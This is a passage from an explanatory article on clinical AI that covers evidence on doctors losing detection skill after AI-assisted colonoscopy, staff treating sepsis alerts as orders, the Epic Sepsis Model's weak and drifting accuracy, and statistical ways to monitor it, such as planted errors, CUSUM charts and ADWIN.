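The weak point of the study is the comparison with the earlier months. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, notes that busier or more tired doctors might find fewer adenomas whether or not they had ever used AI. The new system may also have changed how the departments worked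 in other ways that the study did not measure. Osmani questions whether doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may only have changed their habits.

The patients may also have differed. Those in the later group were slightly younger, and younger people have fewer adenomas. The statistical adjustment grouped patients only as under 60 or 60 and over. The reason for the colonoscopy was missing from the records of more than a third of patients. But the later group also included more men, who have more adenomas, so not all the known differences would lower the number of adenomas.

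The AI-assisted colonoscopies add to the doubt. Even with the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than they had found unaided a few months earlier. In earlier randomised trials, AI had raised the detection rate by about eight percentage points. The rate was low both with and without AI, as it would have been if the later patients had fewer adenomas or the doctors were rushed. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that the earlier trials exaggerated the benefit of AI because using it on some days had already made doctors worse on the others. The Polish figures fit both explanations. Records from similar clinics that didn't introduce AI during those months would have helped to distinguish between them.

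Detection rates fell most at the centres where they had been highest. At one centre, the rate fell by 12.1 percentage points from 39.7%. Part of that fall may also be due to chance, because an unusually good three months is often followed by more ordinary ones.

In a letter about the study that shares its title, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors may redirect their attention when an AI takes over part of the work. For example, doctors might spend less effort on spotting growths and more on exposing the whole bowel wall. Van de Sande and colleagues think this becomes unsafe only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills that staff need when the AI is absent or wrong. Replying to this and other letters, Budzyń and colleagues described their study as hypothesis-generating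 and asked for rigorous trials.

### Later studies in Norway and Japan

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured how often doctors found a polyp at least 5 mm across, which is quicker to record than an adenoma because no laboratory has to confirm it. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study.

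| Colonoscopies with a polyp of 5 mm or more | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The only clear effect was that the less experienced doctors found more polyps while the AI was on. Neither group's rate in the last phase differed significantly from its rate in the first. This is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. The less experienced doctors were gaining practice throughout, and the last phase came on average about two years after they joined the study, so ordinary learning could have hidden some loss of skill. Three of these seven doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in that phase.

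Pedersen and colleagues attribute the difference between the Norwegian and Polish results to the timing of the tests. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI when their unaided performance was measured, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. The weakening may therefore wear off once doctors stop using AI.

A Japanese study provides some evidence against that explanation, because doctors there also worked with and without AI during the same period. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, studied a centre that installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms from 2021 to 2023. They compared 2,356 patients examined with AI and 2,356 similar patients examined without it. The examinations were carried out by 53 doctors (*Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al*, 2026). In the rooms without AI, doctors who already had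 high detection rates continued to improve, and the rest showed no significant change. But as Pedersen and colleagues point out, three years is long enough for doctors to improve through practice alone, which could again hide a small loss of skill.

Doctors who learn with AI from the start may even benefit. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, linked AI in initial training to better colonoscopies later, though they evaluated only six doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in just one study, the Polish one. On this evidence, experienced doctors could plausibly become less attentive for a time, but a lasting loss of skill is unproven.

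*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) cites a US survey in which 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians feared losing skills by relying too much on AI. Whether such a loss would matter depends on how often they still need the skill. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) quotes Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and hospital executive who once feared that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, surgeons can deal with many of those complications without opening it.

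The comparison is fair for a skill that the technology has made unnecessary, but weaker for one that staff need to supervise the technology. A doctor who can no longer find an adenoma unaided is also less likely to notice when the AI misses one. Catherine Menon, a computer scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre, adds that a cyber-attack or computer failure can make the AI unavailable without warning.

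### When advice becomes an instruction

Staff can give an alert more weight than its evidence supports. Scientific American describes a case at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Nevada, where a nurse named Adam Hart was helping in the emergency department. An elderly woman arrived with dangerously low blood pressure, and the hospital's AI flagged her for sepsis. The charge nurse told Hart to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart saw that the woman had a dialysis catheter. Her kidneys were not working properly, so the extra fluid could have ended up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to give the fluids anyway because of the alert. Hart refused, and a doctor who overheard the argument ordered dopamine instead, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

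A sepsis alert estimates whether a patient has, or will soon have, sepsis. Testing the alert's accuracy doesn't show whether fluids will help that patient. The alert could have been right about the sepsis and still have led to harmful treatment, because the protocol required staff to act on the warning.

This is Hart's account. The hospital would not comment on the specific case, saying only that AI supports its staff's judgement and does not replace it. It is also unclear whether the hospital had tied the alert to fluids from the start or staff had gradually come to treat it as an order. Only the gradual change would be use drift. A hospital could find out by listing every protocol, standing order and report that relies on a tool's output, and comparing the list with the purpose it originally approved. Counting the tool's patients each month by ward, age and reason for admission would show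 whether its use had spread to new groups of patients. At Vanderbilt, such a count would have shown the expansion directly, so the hospital would not have had to wait for the number of patients screened per true case to jump.

### When agreement rises from 90% to 97%

The other forms of use drift are easiest to measure by how often staff accept or override the tool's recommendations, though the results are hard to interpret. Record systems can log each response, and hospitals have tracked overrides of drug-safety warnings this way for many years.

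Suppose radiologists read 1,000 scans a month with an AI that labels each one as suspicious or clear. In the first month, their final decisions match the AI's labels on 90% of scans. Two years later, they match on 97%. The increase could mean that the tool has improved and earned the radiologists' trust, or that the radiologists have stopped looking at the scans as carefully.

This example assumes, for simplicity, that radiologists never overrule a correct label. In the first month, the AI mislabels 120 scans and the radiologists catch 100 of those errors. The table compares that month with two scenarios that could explain the later figure.

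| Per 1,000 scans | First month | Later, if the tool is better | Later, if checking is weaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI errors | 120 | 36 | 120 |
| Errors that radiologists catch | 100 | 30 | 30 |
| Errors that reach the report | 20 | 6 | 90 |
| Agreement with the AI | 90% | 97% | 97% |

The log is identical in the two later cases, but in one of them 15 times as many errors reach the report. If e is the share of scans on which the AI is wrong, and d is the share of its errors that radiologists catch, then

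agreement = 1 − e × d

If agreement rises from 90% to 97%, e × d has fallen from 0.10 to 0.03, but either factor could have fallen. In practice, radiologists also overrule some correct labels, so agreement can also rise because they make fewer needless corrections. A fall in agreement is just as ambiguous, since the tool may have become worse or staff may have started to dismiss good advice.

### Planted errors

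A hospital can tell the explanations apart by measuring d directly. It takes old scans with known diagnoses, attaches wrong AI labels to them, and mixes them into the radiologists' normal work. In the example, radiologists who check as well as before will catch about 20 of 24 planted errors, but only about six if their checking has weakened as much as in the last column. A difference that large would rarely occur by chance.

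Dividing the share of overruled scans by the catch rate, d, also gives an estimate of the tool's own error rate, e. If staff overrule the AI on 3% of scans, a catch rate of 83% implies that the AI is wrong on 3.6% of scans, and a catch rate of 25% implies that it is wrong on 12%.

Detecting smaller changes requires much larger tests. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 83% to 75%, a hospital would need roughly 370 planted errors in each period. That is a lot of extra reading for a small department, and too many planted errors would make the radiologists unusually alert. The errors also have to resemble the ones the AI really makes. If they are too obvious, everybody will catch them and the test will overstate how many real errors the radiologists catch. The hospital also has to remove the planted scans before they can affect a patient's care.

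Airport security already tests screeners this way, by inserting images of fictional weapons into X-rays of bags. In medicine, researchers have mainly used planted AI errors in experiments, such as the one on mammograms. Using them to routinely monitor hospital staff is still essentially a proposal.

### Second readings, reviewing time and periods without the tool

Blinded second readings don't require invented errors. A second radiologist reads a random sample of the same scans without seeing the AI's label or the first radiologist's decision. Suppose this reader independently catches five in six of the AI's errors, as the radiologists did in the first month. In a sample of 200 scans, the second reading would expose about one uncaught error if the tool had improved, and about 15 if checking had weakened. The real difference would probably be smaller, because the two radiologists are likely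 to misread some of the same scans. The second reader also makes mistakes, so someone has to settle each disagreement, ideally with a later diagnosis. If that reader uses the AI on other days, the Polish study raises the possibility that their unaided reading has declined too.

UK breast screening programmes could use their existing second readings to monitor how much readers rely on AI, if they hid the AI's output from one reader and recorded the two readers' decisions separately.

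Time spent reviewing is easier to measure. If radiologists used to spend 90 seconds on a scan and now spend 20, their manager should ask why. But faster reading can be a benefit of a good tool, and slower reading can mean that staff are dealing with its false alarms. Norway's national endoscopy registry records, to the nearest minute, how long doctors spend inspecting the bowel as they withdraw the camera. In the study by Pedersen and colleagues, both groups of doctors took longer with the AI on. The Polish study had no such records, so nobody can tell whether its doctors had begun to inspect the bowel more quickly on the days without AI.

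The most direct way to measure unaided skill is to have staff work without the tool for a period. The Polish, Norwegian and Japanese hospitals all recorded performance without AI after introducing it, but they did so as part of research projects. Van de Sande and colleagues propose making this routine by scheduling practice with the AI off and auditing performance separately with and without it. Patients examined while the AI is off would lose whatever benefit it provides, so where that benefit is well established, a hospital may prefer to use simulated cases.

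Such audits work better for departments than for individuals. On average, each Polish doctor contributed about 42 colonoscopies before the AI arrived and 34 unassisted ones afterwards. If a doctor's true detection rate is 28%, the rate measured over 42 colonoscopies has a standard error of about seven percentage points, which is more than the fall the study reported. A department can reduce that noise by pooling its doctors' results, but it also needs figures from before the tool arrived. If it starts measuring only afterwards, it can compare days with and without AI, but it can't tell whether its doctors were better at working without AI before it arrived.

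## Why does drift go unnoticed?

A hospital can use a tool that performs poorly or is getting worse for years without realising it. The best-documented example is the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals adopted. The model performed poorly from the start, so much of the problem was not drift.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems sells record software to more than half of US hospitals and health systems. It built its sepsis prediction model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems from 2013 to 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*. The model uses vital signs, laboratory results, medication orders and other data to calculate a score from 0 to 100, which it updates every 15 to 20 minutes. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care* reports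 that 170 hospitals and care providers had introduced the model since 2017. The model did not need FDA review, and nobody had to report harm from it to a central body.

In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 stays at their hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. The model raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis. Of the 843 cases it caught, only 183 were patients who had not received timely antibiotics. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, about 12% of alerts were correct, and the AUC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported.

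Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributed the gap to how sepsis was defined. Epic had used billing codes to decide who had sepsis and counted its onset from the moment a clinician intervened. Epic told Pew that the Michigan team had defined sepsis differently, had not calibrated the model to local patients, and had overlooked two published studies of its performance.

### The pause in April 2020

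Nurses at the Michigan hospital complained of too many alerts more than a year before the study appeared. The hospital paused the alerts in response in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first Covid-19 admission.

*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) attributes the spurious alerts to dataset shift, in which the pandemic changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. Such a change would be concept drift.

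Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts at Michigan and three other health systems. Three weeks before their first Covid-19 cases, the 24 hospitals had 10,159 patients and 953 alerts a day. Three weeks after, they had 6,634 patients and 1,363 alerts a day, so the share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which left them with fewer and sicker patients. If none of the 3,525 missing patients would have triggered an alert, their absence alone would have raised the share of patients with alerts to 14%. But their absence could not have raised the number of alerts, which grew by 43%.

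Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the alerts were accurate, so their counts establish that the workload jumped but not that accuracy fell. They offer another explanation for the complaints, which is that even accurate alerts can overwhelm a ward short of resources. More than a quarter of hospitalised patients in the first wave needed a transfer to intensive care or died, and the extra alerts may have been right about many of them. Singh co-wrote both papers, and the later one is more cautious about dataset shift.

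### Drift, or weak from the start?

The AUC of 0.63 came from patients treated before the pandemic, so Covid-19 cannot explain it. There was also no earlier, better result from Michigan to compare it with. The model may have declined between Epic's 2013–2015 data and 2018, but nobody measured whether it did.

In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested the sepsis model again on 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations from October 2018 to December 2020. Using only scores from before patients met the criteria for sepsis, they found an AUC of 0.62. The period includes most of the pandemic's first year, so a large and lasting fall in the model's ability to rank patients by risk looks unlikely, though pooling the data could hide a short one. Much of the model's apparent skill came from the clinicians' own actions. The AUC was 0.87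 when the researchers used every score up to discharge, but 0.47, no better than chance, when they used only scores from before clinicians ordered tests or treatment for sepsis.

A public health system in Houston switched on the same version in December 2022, a year and a half after the Michigan results. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) examined 145,885 visits to its two emergency departments in 2023. Within a six-hour window, the model caught 14.7% of sepsis cases, and 7.6% of its alerts were correct. Among patients with both an alert and sepsis, half of the alerts came after the sepsis began. The model had been in use for only a month when the study period started, so drift at the hospital is unlikely to explain these results.

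A model's performance also depends on the hospital where it is used. Malcom's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals. The model performed worse at hospitals where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once, perhaps because sepsis is harder to distinguish in people who are already very sick.

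The clearest evidence of slow drift comes from imitations of Epic's model. For *AI Gone Astray* (2022), Yang, Karstens and colleagues built models that use the same kinds of data as Epic's, trained them on intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital from 2008 to 2010, and tested them on later patients.

| AUC of the imitation | 2008–2010 | 2017–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.729 | 0.525 |
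| Neural network without diagnosis codes | 0.716 | 0.671 |
| Regression | 0.706 | 0.626 |
| Regression without diagnosis codes | 0.715 | 0.633 |

In October 2015, the hospital adopted a new set of diagnosis codes that were not in the models' training data. The new codes account for most of the neural network's sharp drop in performance. But the first version of Epic's model is a regression, so the regression imitations resemble it more closely than the neural network does. Their performance fell by about 0.08 with or without the codes, so something else caused their decline. A hospital that retrained its model might have avoided some of this loss.

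### Version 2

Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which a hospital can tune to its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems that had tuned it this way. To compare the health systems, they set the model's threshold at each one to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

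| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged encounters that had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Version 2 did better than version 1 at all four. On the same patients, version 1's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and 7% to 14% of the encounters it flagged had sepsis. With version 2, staff would still have to answer or silence 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who will develop sepsis within 12 hours.

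Hospitals differ too much to rely on one another's results. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught far fewer than 60% of its cases. Wong and colleagues suspect that the model is better at spotting sepsis that begins before patients reach hospital. At Emory, 72% of cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39% at Michigan. Epic also advises against relying on scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so the test left out 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases.

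The study covers the period immediately after each system introduced version 2, so it provides a baseline for measuring drift. It does not show how long the performance will last.

### Outcomes that arrive late or go unrecorded

A hospital cannot tell that a tool is missing more cases unless it knows which patients had the condition. A cancer missed on a mammogram may take years to appear. Sepsis usually becomes apparent within days, but hospitals still lack a reliable record of it. Taylor (2026), in *Only 13% of hospital-onset sepsis meets HAI reporting criteria*, reports that the criteria for healthcare-associated infections capture little of the sepsis that begins in hospital. A hospital that judged its tool by those infection reports would overlook most of these cases.

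A hospital can identify sepsis from the electronic record, but the number of cases it finds depends on the definition it uses. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) compared definitions in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, using a silent run of version 2 of the model at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts health system. Among the same 198,494 encounters, one definition found 5,832 cases and gave an AUC of 0.89, another found 3,881 and gave 0.85, and a third found 2,366 and gave 0.94. A hospital that switched definitions could therefore see its AUC rise or fall by up to 0.09 without any change in the tool.

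The most widely used research definition of sepsis also requires that staff ordered cultures and antibiotics. If neither the tool nor the staff recognise a patient's sepsis, the patient is recorded as not having it, and the tool's failure to alert is scored as correct. Changes in clinical habits can also affect the recorded outcome. In the Boston data, Yang and colleagues found that the average time from admission to recorded sepsis rose from 9 to 12 hours as staff took fewer early samples.

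### Errors that look like illness

When a patient gets worse without an alert, staff have little reason to suspect the AI, because patients also get worse on wards without it. Singh has said that sepsis can be certain in hindsight but is often unclear as it develops. A false alarm is just as hard to recognise, because when a patient doesn't develop sepsis after an alert, prompt treatment might have prevented it.

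The change can also be too small to notice from experience. Guo and colleagues give an example with one extra missed case and seven extra false alarms per 100 patients, a difference no doctor could reliably detect from memory.

In a 2026 survey of 124 people by ECRI, a patient-safety nonprofit, 35% were unsure whether they had encountered an AI output in the past year that they believed was incorrect or misleading. Another 31% said they had, and 34% said they had not. Nine per cent reported that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The uncertainty is notable because most respondents were leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance, though staff who use the tools at the bedside might be more certain. The survey is small and covers individual errors, so it is only indirect evidence about drift.

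### Averages that hide a group of patients

A high overall AUC can hide weaker performance in one group of patients, as it did at Mass General Brigham. The overall AUC there was 0.89, but 68% of the encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission. Few of those patients had sepsis, and most were easy to score as low-risk. The AUC was 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department, who accounted for most of the sepsis cases.

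Dutta and colleagues looked for drift by calculating the overall AUC each week, and found none in just under six months. A decline in performance among patients admitted through the emergency department would have little effect on the overall AUC, because only about 15% of the pairs it compares consist of two such patients. If the AUC within that group fell by 0.10 and nothing else changed, the overall AUC would fall by only 0.015.

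Counting each patient once can also hide the workload. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested version 2, without local tuning, on 31,951 hospitalisations in the Boston area. When they used each patient's highest score, the AUC was 0.86, with six false alerts for every true one. The AUC dropped to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one, when they assessed each prediction over the following eight hours. A committee that sees only the per-patient figures will not understand why nurses are complaining about the alerts.

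### Alerts that staff stop reading

When the first version issued alerts, doctors "tuned them out or hospitals turned them off", according to STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn’t predict victory*. Someone who dismisses an alert without reading it will not find out whether it was wrong, let alone report it. Automation complacency also leads people to miss errors in tools they trust.

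Staff sometimes do report problems. In the Michigan case, nurses reported one and the hospital paused the model within weeks. But the nurses were reacting to a sudden surge, whereas the model's low accuracy in 2018 and 2019 came to light through a formal study.

Complaints also reveal false alarms more reliably than missed cases. A tool that becomes less sensitive may produce fewer alerts. The cancer-centre model that flagged fewer patients during the pandemic would have given doctors less work, and so less reason to complain.

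### Models that hospitals cannot inspect

The American Hospital Association argues in its *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) that the "black box" nature of many AI systems makes the systems' flaws harder for hospitals to find. The association has an interest in this argument, because it represents nearly 5,000 hospitals and other healthcare organisations and wants vendors to take responsibility for monitoring.

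The Epic case suggests that closed models only partly explain why drift goes unnoticed. A closed model makes the cause of a decline harder to find, but a hospital with scores and outcomes can still detect the decline. The hospitals in Michigan and Houston measured the accuracy of the first version of Epic's model without needing its formula, by comparing its stored scores with what happened to patients. Yang and colleagues had to build imitations because the model was not public, but Epic told Pew that more than 2,300 hospitals could see its models and their documentation. Dutta and colleagues confirm that customers can get full details of how Epic developed version 2.

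### Incident forms made for single events

Manufacturers report problems with medical devices to the FDA under the categories of malfunction, injury or death. The American Hospital Association asked the agency to add fields for an algorithm's stability and for differences between its training data and the patients it is now used on.

New fields in incident reports would help someone who already suspects drift, but each report would still describe a single event, and drift is a change in a rate. Suppose the share of correct alerts falls from 12% to 8%. Out of every 100 alerts, 92 are now false instead of 88, and nothing distinguishes the four additional ones from the rest. Even if a nurse reported every false alert, the decline would stay hidden unless someone also counted all the alerts and compared the share of correct ones with an earlier period.

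Some tools would also remain outside the system. The FDA did not review the first version of Epic's model, and the same letter asks the agency to exempt clinical decision support from any new monitoring standards. Depending on how broadly the FDA applies it, that exemption could exclude many risk scores.

ECRI's Problem Reporting Network, which has collected reports of device problems since 1972, now has a pathway for suspected AI errors, including those that staff catch before they reach a patient. Reporting is free and confidential, and ECRI investigates each case and tells the sender what it found. The reports could show that several hospitals have the same fault, which no single hospital would see. But somebody still has to recognise an error to report it, and a third of ECRI's respondents were unsure whether they had seen one.

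### A task that nobody owns

Drift can go unnoticed if vendors and hospitals each wait for the other to collect the figures that would reveal it. Epic criticised the Michigan researchers for not calibrating the model to their patients, which implies that this was the hospital's job. Pew also expects hospital staff to do the monitoring. The American Hospital Association says vendors must be responsible for the continuing integrity of the tools they sell, and that some rural and safety-net hospitals lack the staff to monitor them.

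Michigan had a committee responsible for its clinical AI, which helps explain why it could respond to the nurses so quickly. One hospital's experience cannot prove that such committees work, and a committee that relies only on complaints will still miss a slow decline in performance.

Even when a poor result is published, other hospitals may not act on it. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, Epic reported that more than 100 organisations were still using version 1. Some may have had good reason to keep it, since its AUC reached 0.84 at one of the four systems in the 2026 validation. But it was 0.65 at another, and a hospital that has never tested the model on its own patients cannot know which result is closer to its own.

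## How is falling accuracy detected once outcomes are known?

To check a tool against patients' outcomes, a hospital first chooses a measure of accuracy and works out its normal value. It then collects outcome labels, the recorded facts it compares with the predictions, and recalculates the measure as new labels arrive. If the result differs from normal by more than chance could plausibly explain, the hospital raises an alarm.

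### Choosing a measure and a baseline

The right measure depends on what people use the tool for. The Vanderbilt team monitored its suicide-risk model by the number of patients screened per true case, because that number affects whether the tool is worth its cost to a clinic. Davis and colleagues also followed LACE+, a model that predicts readmission within 30 days and that the hospital at Vanderbilt uses to judge its quality of care. They divided each month's readmissions by the number predicted. The ratio showed no trend for two and a half years from January 2018, but may have drifted downwards in the last year of the study.

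A falling ratio could mean that the hospital was preventing more readmissions, or that the model had begun to overestimate the risk. The ratio can also be 1, its ideal value, when the predictions are wrong. Suppose half the patients get a prediction of 5% when their true risk is 10%, and the other half get 20% when theirs is 15%. The predicted and true risks both average 12.5%, so the ratio is 1.

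The choice of measure also affects how quickly a hospital can react. Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, note that a hospital can chart prediction errors patient by patient but can estimate the AUC only from a batch of patients. Deaths, length of stay and other results of care might show that a tool has stopped helping even though its predictions are still accurate. But Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, warn that this signal comes late and, without a comparison group, cannot show that the tool was responsible.

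The baseline can come from a silent run or the tool's first months. Hospitals were already monitoring other outcomes this way before they had AI. In *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, Sibanda and Sibanda (2007) used births from 2001 to 2004 to calculate how often newborns had a low Apgar score, a rating of their condition shortly after birth. They then compared births in 2005 with that rate, monitoring first-time mothers separately.

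### Control charts

A control chart plots a measure of accuracy over time between two limits that mark its normal range, and a point outside them suggests a cause other than chance. Quality engineers call ordinary month-to-month variation common-cause and unexpected variation special-cause. Feng and colleagues give the example of a tool that predicts blood pressure. Some error is unavoidable because blood pressure varies, but a new hospital guideline for treating low blood pressure could make the predictions unexpectedly worse.

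Suppose a hospital obtains labels for 200 outputs a month, and 10% are normally wrong. The monthly error rate then has a standard error of about 2.1 percentage points. By convention the limits are three standard errors from the baseline, here 3.6% and 16.4%. If the true error rate jumps to 20%, the first month's rate has about a 90% chance of exceeding the upper limit. If it rises only to 13%, each month has less than a 10% chance of exceeding the limit, so the hospital will wait 11 months on average for an alarm.

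### The CUSUM chart

A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, detects small but lasting changes sooner because it adds up the evidence from every output instead of judging each month separately. Hospitals often use it to monitor surgeons. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* gives the usual form for a yes-or-no outcome. Applied to a tool's errors, it is

S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + w)

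w = ln(p1 / p0) after an error

w = ln((1 − p1) / (1 − p0)) after a correct output

Here p0 is the acceptable error rate, p1 is the higher rate the hospital wants to detect, and t counts the outputs. Each w measures how much better the latest result fits p1 than p0. The sum S starts at zero and cannot fall below it. Otherwise, a long run of good results would make S negative and delay a later alarm. The hospital raises an alarm when S reaches a chosen limit, h.

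For a rise in the error rate from 10% to 20%, each error adds ln 2, or 0.69, to S and each correct output subtracts 0.12, so it takes about six correct outputs to cancel one error. At an error rate of 10%, there are nine correct outputs for every error, and S keeps returning to zero. At 20%, there are four, and S rises by an average of 0.044 per output. The additions and subtractions balance at an error rate of about 14.5%.

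The limit determines both how quickly the chart detects a real change and how often it gives a false alarm. Statisticians describe each by an average run length, the average number of outputs before an alarm. The approximate values for this example are:

| Limit h | Outputs before a false alarm, if the error rate stays at 10% | Outputs before an alarm, if the error rate is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 600 | 50 |
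| 4 | 1,800 | 75 |
| 5 | 5,000 | 100 |

Raising the limit from 3 to 5 doubles the detection delay but makes false alarms about eight times rarer. With 200 outputs a month, the hospital would have a false alarm about every two years instead of every three months, and would still detect a doubling of the error rate in about two weeks.

A chart tuned to detect a doubling is poor at detecting a rise to 13%, which is below the balance point. A hospital that wants to detect a rise that small can set p1 to 13%. If it also sets the limit so that false alarms are as rare as on the monthly chart, the CUSUM takes about five months to detect the rise, compared with 11.

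These calculations assume that every patient has the same chance of an error. If a hospital starts treating harder cases, the error rate can rise without any fault in the tool. A risk-adjusted CUSUM accounts for this by using a separate expected probability for each patient. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a 2026 simulation study, applied the method to imaging AI. Its charts adjust for characteristics such as age and sex, and are designed to detect a doubling or halving of the odds of a positive finding. They track how often the AI reports a finding, not whether the AI is right, so they cannot measure accuracy on their own.

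### Monitoring calibration

Counting errors works for a tool that gives a yes-or-no answer, but a risk score can become badly calibrated without making many more errors at its threshold. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) tested a system that monitors calibration directly and was first published in 2020.

The system keeps a calibration curve, which links each predicted risk to the observed rate of the outcome, and adjusts it slightly each time a new outcome arrives. If the model predicts a 20% risk for a patient but the current curve shows a rate of 16% for such patients, the calibration error is four percentage points. The system passes the series of errors to a drift detector called ADWIN (adaptive windowing).

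ADWIN keeps recent errors in a window of variable length. *One or two things we know about concept drift* explains that ADWIN tries each possible dividing point in the window and compares the average error before it with the average after it. If the largest difference is too big to be plausibly due to chance, ADWIN uses that dividing point to estimate when the change began. Davis, Dorn and colleagues used a version that responds only when calibration gets worse. It also returns a window of recent patients for recalibrating the model.

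In earlier simulations and case studies, the system detected calibration drift accurately. In the simulations, the windows it returned contained mainly data from after the drift began. This matters because recalibrating mostly on patients from before the drift would correct only part of the error.

The 2025 study tested the monitoring system on past records from US veterans' hospitals. The researchers used operations from 2013 to train three random forest models to predict death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. They then applied the models to 1,567,321 operations from 2014 to 2023, with and without monitoring.

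| Model | Recalibrations | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 2 | 2014, 2018 |
| Readmission | 6 | 2014 (twice), 2017, 2018, 2020 (twice) |
| Pneumonia | 4 | 2014, 2016, 2020 (twice) |

All three models needed recalibration within a year of their training data, but this is only a rough measure of how fast the system reacts, because nobody knows when drift began in these records. The pneumonia model had also predicted about 8% too many cases in its initial test on 2013 data, so its first recalibration may partly have corrected an error present from the start. The pattern of recalibrations suggests that a fixed schedule would have suited these models badly. Annual updates would have been too frequent for the death model in most years and too infrequent for the readmission model in 2014 and 2020.

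The recalibrations kept the predicted risks of death and pneumonia close to the observed rates, but did not restore those models' accuracy, the share of patients they classified correctly at a fixed threshold. For the readmission model, calibration and accuracy returned to their original levels or better, but sensitivity fell below its original level. A hospital that monitored only calibration would have concluded that all three models had been fixed.

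### Repeated checks and false alarms

If a test has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time it is run, repeated checks make at least one false alarm more likely. A hospital that runs the test monthly on new data from a stable tool has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, and weekly checks raise that to 93%. Tracking several measures or groups of patients raises the chance further. *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, a 2026 workshop paper, argues that researchers usually judge drift detectors by how well they catch artificial changes and overlook the false alarms that build up in continuous use.

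According to Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, ADWIN limits the chance of a false alarm within one window, but not over the whole life of a tool as the tests accumulate. A CUSUM also produces a false alarm eventually, but its control limit sets the average time before that happens.

Farran proposes a calibration monitor that has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long it runs. The monitor records where each actual result falls in the range of results that the model predicted, and ranks that position among all the earlier ones. If calibration has not changed, every rank is equally likely. The monitor starts with 1 imaginary unit and repeatedly bets that the ranks will be uneven. These bets are fair as long as calibration has not changed, and a gambler who makes only fair bets has at most a 5% chance of ever turning 1 unit into 20. The monitor therefore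 raises an alarm when it reaches 20 units.

The disadvantage is slow detection. Because a change might begin at any time, the monitor spreads its first unit over all possible starting dates, with less on the later ones. Detecting a change after years of stability therefore takes stronger evidence. Results from after the change also join the comparison set, which gradually makes new results look normal again, so the monitor may never detect a change that it misses early on.

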